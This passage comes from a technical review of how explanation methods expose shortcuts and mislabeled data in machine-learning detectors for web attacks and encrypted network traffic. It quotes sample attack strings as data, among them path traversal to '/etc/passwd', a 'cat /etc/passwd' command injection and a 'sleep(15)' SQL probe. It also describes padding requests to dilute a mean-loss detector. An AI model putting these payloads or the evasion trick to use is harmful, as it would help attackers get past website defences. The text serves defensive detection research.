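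On CSIC, the web-shop dataset that Li and colleagues also used, the method highlighted words such as `DROP`, `TABLE` and `SELECT` in SQL injections. But the backslash (203) and the letter `r` (175) had the highest totals over 50 similar attacks, compared with 68 for the plus sign. Gniewkowski and colleagues had written each line ending as the four characters `\r\n`, so a typical request contains about 20 backslashes, and this frequency accounts for part of the total. They also found that every attack in the dataset ended with `\n` instead of `\r\n`, so a classifier could separate the classes by the last line ending without using the payload. They wonder how many other researchers had the same problem.

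A second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, had similar flaws. All its web attacks targeted one practice application, while the normal requests went to many sites. The researchers removed three obvious giveaways, including a header that every attack contained, and the classifier still reached an F1 score of 0.999. The explanations highlighted the `Accept` and `Accept-Encoding` headers, which were nearly identical in almost all the attacks. The researchers don't report retraining the classifier without those headers to confirm that it relied on them.

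Gniewkowski and colleagues later developed Sec2vec (2023), which compares RoBERTa with other ways of turning requests into vectors and explains the labels with SHAP. In *X-WAD*, Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin (2026) describe Sec2vec's random forest as trained only on normal samples. This is puzzling because an ordinary random forest needs at least two classes to learn from.

Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin raise two familiar objections to removing single tokens. The shortened request may be malformed and therefore unlike the model's training data, and the rest of the attack may keep the score high, as with the quote and OR in the toy detector. SHAP removes tokens in combination, which helps with the second problem but not the first.

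### A loss for every token

X-WAD avoids removing anything. Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin, who work at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Italy, fine-tune a language model on normal requests and then measure how well it predicts each token of a new one. If the model gives the actual token i a probability Pᵢ, the loss for that token is

ℓᵢ = −log Pᵢ, and therefore Pᵢ = e^(−ℓᵢ)

This quantity is also known as surprisal. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes it as a measure of how unexpected an event is. A certain token has a loss of 0, a token with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and a token with a probability of 0.001 has a loss of about 6.9. The score of a request with N tokens is the mean loss:

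score = (1/N) × Σ ℓᵢ

The threshold is μ + 0.5σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for a separate set of normal requests. If the scores followed a bell curve, this threshold would flag about 31% of normal requests. The false-alarm rates were between 1% and 5%, so most scores are probably near zero, with a few far above.

Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin tried two models of roughly 400 million parameters each. SmolLM2 processes text from left to right and predicts each token from the ones before it, so a single run gives all the losses. ModernBERT, the model behind DroidDetect, predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides of it. Hiding one token at a time would take 200 runs for a 200-token request, so X-WAD hides every fifth token in each run. The first run hides tokens 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second hides 2, 7, 12 and so on, and after five runs the model has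 predicted every token once.

With this spacing, each run hides 20% of the request from the model. *ADALog* (2025), which applies a masked model to system logs, reports that moderate masking rates such as 15% or 25% worked at least as well as hiding single tokens. ADALog also produces heatmaps, but according to Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin, these heatmaps combine many logs to show where anomalies tend to occur, so they can't explain a single alarm.

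X-WAD's heatmap colours each token of a request according to its probability, from no colour for the most predictable tokens to purple for the least. Making the heatmap takes almost no extra computation, since the detector has already computed every token's loss to get the score. In one attack, the heatmap marks `../../etc/passwd` in purple. This path leads out of the website's folder to the server's list of user accounts. The attacker had put it in the `Referer` header, which normally contains the address of the previous page.

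The colours show each token's contribution to the score less exactly than the losses do. A token with a loss of 12 adds twice as much to the score as one with a loss of 6, but both have probabilities below 0.3%, so they look equally purple. Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin write that the colouring adapts to each model and request, so an analyst shouldn't compare shades between requests.

### Why a token was unexpected

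The losses add up to exactly N times the score, so we know how much each token contributed. But as with Xu and colleagues' detector of AI-written code, the losses don't show why a token was unexpected, because each loss depends on other tokens.

Suppose a customer of the web shop types a postcode into the field for first names. SmolLM2 would give the digits a high loss, though they would be ordinary in the postcode field. The parameter's name makes the digits unexpected, but it comes before them and would get a low loss. ModernBERT uses the digits when it predicts the parameter's name, so it might highlight the name as well. The two heatmaps would then differ even though they reflect the same mismatch.

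The `Referer` example has the same ambiguity. The path is suspicious in itself and also in a strange place. Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin mention both facts, but the purple tokens can't show how much each contributed. An analyst could move the path to another field and recompute the losses.

An unexpected token may also be harmless. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) examines a detector that applies the same kind of score to records of employees' activity, and stresses that a high score means poor prediction, not necessarily malicious intent. The text this detector predicts includes each employee's simulated personality traits and actions. By the formula, an employee with unusual traits would get a higher score even on an uneventful day. Web requests also contain harmless text that no model can predict, such as random session identifiers.

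### Short payloads in long requests

Averaging also makes the score depend on the length of the request. Take an invented request of 200 tokens. The payload has 8 tokens with a loss of 6 each, and the other 192 tokens have a loss of 0.1 each. The mean is

(192 × 0.1 + 8 × 6) / 200 = 67.2 / 200 = 0.336

The payload accounts for 48 of the total loss of 67.2, or 71%, although it makes up only 4% of the tokens. If the request had 200 more ordinary tokens, perhaps from a long cookie or comment, the payload's losses would stay the same, but the mean would fall to 87.2 / 400 = 0.218. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector would flag the first request and miss the second. An attacker could therefore evade detection by padding requests with ordinary text.

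*X-SPUR* (2026), a detector for the data networks inside cars, averages only the highest 3% or 5% of the losses, because many attacks affect only a few fields and a full average would dilute them. This is how the invented request would score with each method:

| Request | Mean of all losses | Mean of the top 5% | Mean of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ordinary tokens, no payload | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
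| Payload and 192 ordinary tokens | 0.34 | 4.82 | 6.00 |
| Payload and 392 ordinary tokens | 0.22 | 2.46 | 4.03 |

Padding still lowers the attack's score, but it remains far above the harmless request's. The advantage would be smaller in practice, because real harmless requests also have some unpredictable tokens, and a method that uses only the highest losses would give those tokens more weight.

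The heatmap would still show an attack that the average misses, because the eight tokens would be as purple in the long request as in the short one. Purple tokens in a missed attack therefore suggest that normal tokens diluted the average. If the payload has no colour, the model scored its tokens as normal, and a better way of averaging the scores won't help.

### An attack the models considered normal

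Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin found the second kind of failure when they tested X-WAD on SR-BH2020. Sureda Riera, Bermejo Higuera and colleagues (2022) published this dataset in *SR-BH 2020 multi-label dataset*. It covers 12 days of web requests to a honeypot, a server put online to attract attackers, which ran the blogging software WordPress. It has 525,195 requests labeled normal and 382,619 labeled as attacks. The dataset has become a common benchmark, and Luo and Zhao's team also tested WADBERT on it.

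X-WAD trained its models on 70% of the normal requests, used another 20% to set the threshold, and tested on the remaining normal requests and all the attacks. ModernBERT missed 23.96% of the attacks and SmolLM2 missed 14.82%. Changing the learning rate, batch size and other training settings made no meaningful difference.

The researchers then looked at heatmaps of the missed attacks. One request was for an address beginning `/blog%7C%7Ccat+%2Fetc%2Fpasswd`, which decodes to `/blog||cat /etc/passwd`. On a Linux server, `cat /etc/passwd` prints the list of user accounts, and `||` attaches it to another command. The attack is badly formed because the command is in the middle of a web address, but any analyst would recognise it. Both models gave these tokens low losses, especially ModernBERT.

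There were at least two possible reasons. The models were trained on general text before fine-tuning, and `/etc/passwd` is a familiar file name in writing about computers, so they might have predicted it easily. Or the training data might have included the same attack labeled "normal". Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin searched the normal requests for the pattern and found it in a substantial number of them.

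They then collected other attack patterns from the missed requests, searched for those too, and concluded that about 13.8% of the dataset was mislabeled. As with the planted backdoors in code models, the detectors had learned to accept certain attacks, though here nobody appears to have put them in the training data on purpose.

### How the wrong labels arose

The labels in SR-BH2020 come from ModSecurity, a web application firewall that logged suspicious requests without blocking them. The dataset's creators say they checked the labels by manual and semi-manual analysis, but *SR-BH 2020*, a description of the dataset by the German research group FKIE-CAD, notes that they give no further details. It adds that the 58% share of normal traffic is unusually high for a honeypot.

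The sample requests that FKIE-CAD prints include some of the errors. Several contain `sleep(15)`, which tells a database to wait 15 seconds. If the reply is slow, the attacker knows that the server ran the command. One request with `/ sleep(15)` in a parameter value is labeled "SQL injection". A request two seconds later has the same text in the URL path but is labeled "normal".

Osama, Elebiary and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Web Payload Classification Using WAMM*, had already found the problem without heatmaps. They searched the requests labelled normal for 127 patterns of known attacks and found matches in about 10%. They then gave all 525,195 of these requests to a language model, Qwen3-8B, which classified 48,522 (9.2%) as attacks. Experts reviewed more than 300 randomly selected requests and agreed with the language model every time. The attack labels also had errors. For example,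 a class meant for requests with a faked origin contained a different type of attack.

The two estimates are hard to compare because Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin's 13.8% "of the dataset" could refer to all requests or only to the normal ones. They relabeled about 72,000 requests if it refers to the normal ones, and about 125,000, or 24% of the normal class, if it refers to all requests. Both numbers are well above the other estimate of 48,522. Their patterns may have matched attacks that Qwen3-8B missed, or harmless requests. Still, the dataset almost certainly has mislabeled attacks, since two teams using different methods each found tens of thousands of them in the normal class.

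These errors also cast doubt on the high accuracy reported for some ordinary classifiers. Osama and colleagues cite E-WebGuard, a detector with a reported accuracy of more than 99% on SR-BH2020, but they found that at least 5.3% of all the dataset's labels are wrong. If E-WebGuard's test data had the same share of errors, the detector must have reproduced about four out of five of them to reach that accuracy.

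### Before and after relabeling

Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin changed the label of every normal request that contained one of their patterns, and trained both models again:

| Model | Labels | Missed attacks (%) | False alarms (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Original | 23.96 | 1.68 | 0.862 |
| ModernBERT | Corrected | 3.02 | 2.29 | 0.983 |
| SmolLM2 | Original | 14.82 | 5.05 | 0.913 |
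| SmolLM2 | Corrected | 2.12 | 1.10 | 0.988 |

The share of missed attacks fell in every class that had missed attacks, except "protocol manipulation". In the `cat /etc/passwd` request, both models now gave the command high losses. SmolLM2 highlighted the whole command and some harmless tokens, while ModernBERT highlighted only parts of the command but made fewer mistakes elsewhere. General pre-training is therefore unlikely to explain the earlier low losses, because both models had the same pre-training as before.

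The rows for each model aren't directly comparable because the second test uses different labels. The relabeled requests joined the test set as attacks, and they should be easy to catch because they contain exactly the patterns that the researchers had just removed from the training data. But this can't explain most of the improvement. ModernBERT originally missed about 92,000 attacks. If it had caught every newly labeled attack but still missed those 92,000, it would have missed 18% to 20% of the total. For SmolLM2, the figure would be 11% to 12%. The retrained models must therefore have caught many of the attacks they had missed before.

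It is less clear how well the retrained models would detect other attacks. Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin identified patterns in attacks from the test set, removed those patterns from the training data and tested the models on the same attacks. Mislabeled attacks with patterns they didn't notice would still be in the training data, so the models could still miss new attacks of that kind. A better test would compare the original and retrained models on the same set of requests, labeled by somebody else.

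They checked only some of the changed labels by hand and acknowledge that they may have relabeled harmless requests as attacks. In the new test, flagging such a request counts as a success. They consider this error less serious because an operator can see and correct a false alarm, while a missed attack goes unnoticed. That is reasonable for running a detector, but counting false alarms as successes probably makes the false-alarm figures too low.

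Those figures also need caution because the data is repetitive. Osama and colleagues discarded about 519,000 of the 525,195 normal requests when they removed those that closely resembled others. With a random split, most normal requests in the test set therefore probably have near copies in the training set. A false-alarm rate of 1% or 2% on such requests is weak evidence of how the detector would treat a legitimate request it hadn't seen before, such as one introduced by a website update.

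ModernBERT's training time also fell, from 18 hours to four and a half. Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin think the model had been memorising individual requests because of contradictory labels, and the scores of normal requests did become less concentrated near zero after the correction. But the model trains only on normal requests, without labels, so it's unclear how contradictory labels would affect it. The corrected training set was also smaller, which could explain some of the time saved.

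The heatmap showed that the command itself had low losses, which ruled out dilution and gave the researchers a reason to search the training data. They had found the failures because the test set had labels. For websites without labeled attacks, they suggest applying X-WAD to a random sample of the requests that the detector accepts. An analyst would have to read those requests closely, because an attack that the model has learned to treat as normal would have no colour.

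## Packet bytes and flow statistics: explanations that expose shortcuts

An analyst who sees `cat /etc/passwd` highlighted in a web request can recognise the command, but many network detectors work on input that nobody can read this way. Some take the raw bytes of packets, the small units in which data travels over a network, and most of those bytes may be encrypted. Others take statistics about a flow (the series of packets that two programs exchange over one connection), such as its duration, packet sizes and control flags. If an explanation highlights byte 49 or the maximum packet length, the analyst has to find out what that input represents and why it differed between the classes in the training data.

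### A tree that imitates the classifier

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a tool called Trustee for this kind of investigation. Attribution scores the features of one input, whereas Trustee describes the classifier's behaviour on a whole dataset. It does so with a surrogate model, in this case a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about single features that ends in a label. Trustee needs only the classifier's labels, so it works with any kind of model:

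1. Run the classifier on its training data and record its labels, which replace the true ones.
2. Draw a random 30% of the data and train a tree on part of it.
3. Test the tree on the rest of the sample. Where its label differs from the classifier's, add another copy of that example to the data, with the classifier's label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 fifty times, and keep the tree that agrees best with the classifier.
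5. Prune this tree to the k branches that classify the most examples.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 ten times, and choose the tree that agrees most with the other nine.

These numbers and k = 10 are suggested starting values. Step 3 makes difficult examples more common in later samples. It reduced the size of the largest tree that Jacobs and colleagues tested by about 20% and improved agreement by 2% to 3%.

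Trustee's decision trees had a reported agreement of at least 0.99 with each of the seven published models it was applied to. For classifiers, agreement is the F1 score of the tree's labels, treating the classifier's labels as correct. Pruning the tree can lower agreement. For Kitsune, which gives network traffic an anomaly score, agreement is measured as R². The full tree reached 0.99, but the three branches that a person would read reached 0.94.

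### Three bytes of VPN traffic

One of the seven models is a convolutional network that recognises VPN traffic, which passes through an encrypted tunnel. Its input is the first 784 bytes of each recorded session, and its developers reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee's tree uses only bytes 43, 47 and 49, yet it gave the same label as the network on every test example.

To find out what those bytes meant, Jacobs and colleagues compared the recordings. The non-VPN recordings contain Ethernet headers, which carry the addresses of devices on the local network, and about 90% of the VPN recordings do not. From byte 40 onwards, the same position therefore has a different meaning in each class. In most VPN samples, byte 49 is the protocol number, which is 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP. In the non-VPN samples, it is the fourth byte of the sender's Ethernet address, which can be anything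 from 0 to 255. Checking whether byte 49 is at most 17 separates the classes almost perfectly. The main exceptions are two computers whose addresses have 13 and 2 in that position.

Jacobs and colleagues then changed the three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble non-VPN traffic. A network that followed the tree's rule would have mislabeled every one of these samples. They also altered longer stretches:

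| Bytes altered | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes had no effect, so the network didn't need them, even though the tree had imitated it perfectly. Other bytes also revealed whether the traffic used a VPN. Byte 23, where the recording software stores the type of network link, may be one of them, since it is 1 in the non-VPN sample and 101 in the VPN sample that Jacobs and colleagues print.

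The tree was still useful, because it led the researchers to the mismatched headers. The last row of the table, where the network does little better than guessing, supports their conclusion that the network relied on shortcuts near the start of the recording. But input altered this heavily is out-of-distribution, and the first 128 bytes include some of the actual traffic. Retraining the network on recordings without the extra headers would have been a cleaner test.

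### A Heartbleed detector that missed Heartbleed

Another model is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, that identifies 13 types of attack from 78 flow statistics. It was highly accurate on its dataset, CIC-IDS-2017. One of the attacks is Heartbleed, in which the attacker sends a server a short message but states that it is much longer. A vulnerable server pads its reply to the stated length with data from its memory.

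Trustee's full tree for this forest had 899 nodes, so Jacobs and colleagues pruned it to three branches. The pruned tree's first split identifies every Heartbleed sample using a threshold of about 12,000 bytes on the size of the server's largest packet. This rule looks sensible, because the attack works by making the server send back too much data.

When Jacobs and colleagues removed this feature, the total time between the server's packets separated the Heartbleed samples almost as well. In the recordings, the attacker had never closed the connection between messages. They therefore used the same attack software to generate 1,000 new attacks, but closed the connection after each reply. The largest packets stayed about the same size, while the total time became much shorter. The forest detected none of the new attacks.

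This result counts against the tree as well as the forest. The new attacks still had very large replies, so the tree would presumably have labeled all 1,000 "Heartbleed" and disagreed with the forest on every one, even though the two agreed almost perfectly on the original data. An analyst who had read only the tree would have expected the forest to detect the new attacks.

The forest had little chance of learning a general rule from this dataset. A quarter of the data contained only three Heartbleed flows, which implies that the training data contained about nine. Jacobs and colleagues had balanced the classes by repeating rare examples, but the copies added no variety.

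### What high agreement can prove

An accurate tree will agree closely with an accurate classifier, even if the two have no features in common. If each mislabels at most 1% of a dataset, they must agree on at least 98% of it. Jacobs and colleagues found that selecting trees for agreement with the classifier rather than for accuracy made no significant difference, because the classifiers they tested were so accurate.

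A small tree with high agreement shows that a simple rule is enough to reproduce the labels in the data. Someone who knows the subject must then decide whether the rule is a shortcut. Jacobs and colleagues point out that a small tree can also mean the task is easy and needs no machine learning.

Choosing the most typical of ten trees guards against an unlucky sample. Without this step, some trees in a test of 50 runs agreed with the others only about 80% of the time. But all the trees learn from the same dataset. If two features always occur together there, repeating the procedure can't show which one the classifier uses. To find out, researchers need inputs that have one feature without the other, like the altered VPN samples and the new Heartbleed attacks.

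### Header and payload bytes

Each packet has a header, which holds addresses and other delivery information, and a payload, which should be unreadable in encrypted traffic. In *Explaining Deep Learning Models for Per-packet Encrypted Network Traffic Classification*, Garcia, Bartlett and colleagues (2022) examined a convolutional network that identifies the type of traffic, such as email or file transfer, from up to 1,500 bytes of a single packet. They used plain gradients and found the strongest attributions in the header for both correct and incorrect labels.

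In one email packet that the network had labeled "file transfer" with 99% confidence, the highest attributions were on the IP address bytes, which preprocessing had replaced with zeros. Garcia and colleagues speculate that the network had learned to associate the zeros with file transfer. But if every packet has zeros there, they can't help distinguish traffic types. A plain gradient can still be large at a byte that never changes. Multiplying the gradient by the input would have given those bytes a score of 0.

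They also describe a high attribution on the first byte of the remaining header as a congestion signal, which shows how easily even specialists can misread a heatmap of bytes. In the IPv4 format, the first byte contains the version and header length, and the congestion bits are in the second.

To check whether the payload mattered, Garcia and colleagues retrained the network on only the first 60 bytes of each packet, which include up to 20 bytes of payload when the headers are short. The average F1 score rose by about 2% for traffic types and 4% for applications, and the retrained networks were 11 to 20 times smaller. The rest of the payload was therefore unnecessary, but the original network may still have used it.

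High attribution on an encrypted payload would be a warning sign. Good encryption makes the bytes look random, so they should contain no pattern that identifies an application. *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to models that learn by predicting hidden bytes of encrypted payloads. If such bytes seem to matter, some of the payload may be unencrypted. *FlowCLIP* (2026) warns that some datasets contain unencrypted payloads, and that others include the server's name in readable form, which newer encryption can hide. The classifier could also be using the packet's length, which it can infer from where the padding begins.

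### Recognising the connection instead of the website

Attributions on the header aren't necessarily reassuring either. Zhao and colleagues re-examined five pre-trained models for encrypted traffic, for which papers have reported accuracy of up to 98%. Most earlier studies that classified single packets had assigned them to the training and test data at random, so packets from the same flow appeared in both.

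Each side of a TCP connection numbers its data upward from a random starting value, so packets from one flow have similar sequence and acknowledgement numbers. Together, the two numbers work almost like a 64-bit identifier for the flow. A classifier can match a test packet to a flow in its training data and output that flow's label without learning anything about the website or application.

Zhao and colleagues put all the packets of a flow on the same side of the split and tested the models on traffic from 120 websites. For the results in the first column, they trained the whole model on the task. For those in the second, they kept the pre-trained part fixed and trained only a small classifier on top.

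| Model | Accuracy, whole model trained (%) | Accuracy, pre-trained part fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 28.0 | 10.9 |
| YaTC | 36.6 | 15.5 |
| NetMamba | 40.7 | 8.8 |
| TrafficFormer | 43.7 | 29.7 |
| netFound | 39.9 | 1.9 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Pcap-Encoder, the paper's own model, was trained to extract information from headers and ignore payloads. It did far better than the other pre-trained models, but a simple classifier without pre-training did as well or better.

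Keeping each flow's packets on one side of the train/test split doesn't remove every shared identifier. In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) also kept all the flows started by the same computer on one side. On a dataset of VPN and ordinary traffic, YaTC's F1 score was 78.3 when flows were split at random and 23.2 under this stricter split. They also varied the share of source addresses that occurred in both training and test data. Raising that share from none to all increased accuracy by 32 to 33 points, but by only about 8 points after they masked addresses, ports and similar fields.

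A classifier can even recognise which recording a flow came from without seeing any identifier. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, gave their model only packet sizes, directions and timing. On a set of 5G recordings, each from a single application, it scored 0.992 with a random split and 0.567 when all flows from a recording were kept on the same side of the split. Part of the fall is due to applications missing from the training data, since some had only one or two recordings. Still, an attribution for the random-split result could highlight only sizes, directions and timing, which an analyst would consider legitimate evidence.

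Sharma and colleagues recommend checking a dataset before training a classifier on it, by fitting a small decision tree to one identifier at a time. On the 5G data, a tree given only the server's address scored 0.999. On a second dataset, from a national research network, splitting the training and test data by recording day or by user's computer made no difference, but testing on servers absent from training lowered the model's score from 0.781 to 0.588. The right way to split the data therefore depends on how it was collected.

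### Correlated features

Flow statistics overlap by construction. If a flow has many packets per second, for instance, the gaps between them must be short. Suppose a dataset has two features, r for a high packet rate and g for short gaps. In half of the flows both are 1 and the label is "attack", and in the other half both are 0. The four detectors below give the correct score for every flow in this dataset. The table shows SHAP attributions for an attack, with values for missing features drawn independently from the data:

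| Detector's formula | Packet rate | Short gaps |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.5 | 0 |
| g | 0 | 0.5 |
| (r + g) / 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2r − g | 1 | −0.5 |

Either feature can get the credit, or the two can share it. In the last row, short gaps count as evidence against an attack, although they occur only in attacks. Each explanation is faithful to its formula, but SHAP can distinguish the formulas only by scoring flows with a high packet rate and long gaps, which can't exist. Another version of SHAP fills in missing features with values that fit the known ones. It gives each feature 0.25 for all four detectors, including the two that ignore one feature.

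Yu and colleagues found that different measures of importance give different results on real traffic. They ranked 22 packet fields in 12 runs, using four methods, on data from 120 websites. The source address was among the top five in 11 runs, and removing it and retraining the classifier lowered performance by 22.4 points. The destination address was among the top five in 8 runs, but removing it did not lower performance, presumably because the classifier could get the same information from other fields.

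Jacobs and colleagues found an extreme case in nPrintML, an attack detector that treats each of 4,480 header bits as a feature. They removed the most important fields one at a time and retrained the detector after each removal. With a single field of TCP options left, it still had an F1 score of 0.990.

Retraining without a feature shows whether a classifier can do without it, but not whether the original classifier used it. When Yu and colleagues set the IP addresses to zero in the test data only, YaTC and NetMamba lost 11 to 13 points. When they zeroed the addresses in the training data too, both models recovered almost all of the loss. The original models may have relied on the addresses, and the retrained ones learned to use other features instead, or the unfamiliar zeros may have disrupted the original models' predictions. ET-BERT, by contrast, remained 47.1 points below its original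 score on the website data, so it seems to have had no adequate substitute for the addresses.

### Explanations of smart-home attacks

Correlated features may also explain some puzzling results in *Diagnosing Unknown Attacks in Smart Homes Using Abductive Reasoning* (Ramkumar, Cai and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained random forests on flows to and from household devices such as smart lights and speakers. Precision and recall were perfect for most attacks, which the researchers took as a sign of overfitting. They then compared several kinds of explanation with their own system, which diagnoses attacks from written security rules.

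For a flood of HTTP requests against a Philips Hue lighting hub, SHAP identified important features but did not show why they mattered or what values would have been normal. Some of LIME's explanations treated the presence of HTTP as evidence of harmless traffic, although the attack consisted of HTTP requests. In LIME's explanations, the time between packets also counted towards "harmless" for one attack flow and towards "attack" for another. For an attack on an Amazon Echo Dot, most of LIME's top ten features counted towards "harmless", although the forest had correctly labeled the flow an attack.

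Ramkumar and colleagues suggest that the features interact in complicated ways, or that many small contributions outweighed the top ten, but they didn't test either idea. The explanations could be faithful, since a detector like 2r − g also gives a negative score to a genuine indicator of an attack. The time between packets could also count for an attack at one value and against it at another. But LIME's results vary between runs, and they looked at only ten predictions per attack, so some of the odd signs may be noise.

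Another of their results fits the idea of correlated features better. They measured permutation importance, the loss of accuracy when one feature's values are shuffled across flows. It was 0 for most features, which the researchers attribute to overfitting or to very simple patterns in the data. We would also expect this if other features can stand in for the shuffled one, as with the quote and OR in the toy detector.

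The forest's own importance ranking for the lighting hub included the timestamp among its top ten features. Ramkumar and colleagues write that they couldn't tell what was abnormal about it. The timestamp may have been a shortcut, because if the attack and the ordinary traffic were recorded at different times, the time alone would separate them. Testing the forest on a flood from another day would help show whether it had relied on the date.
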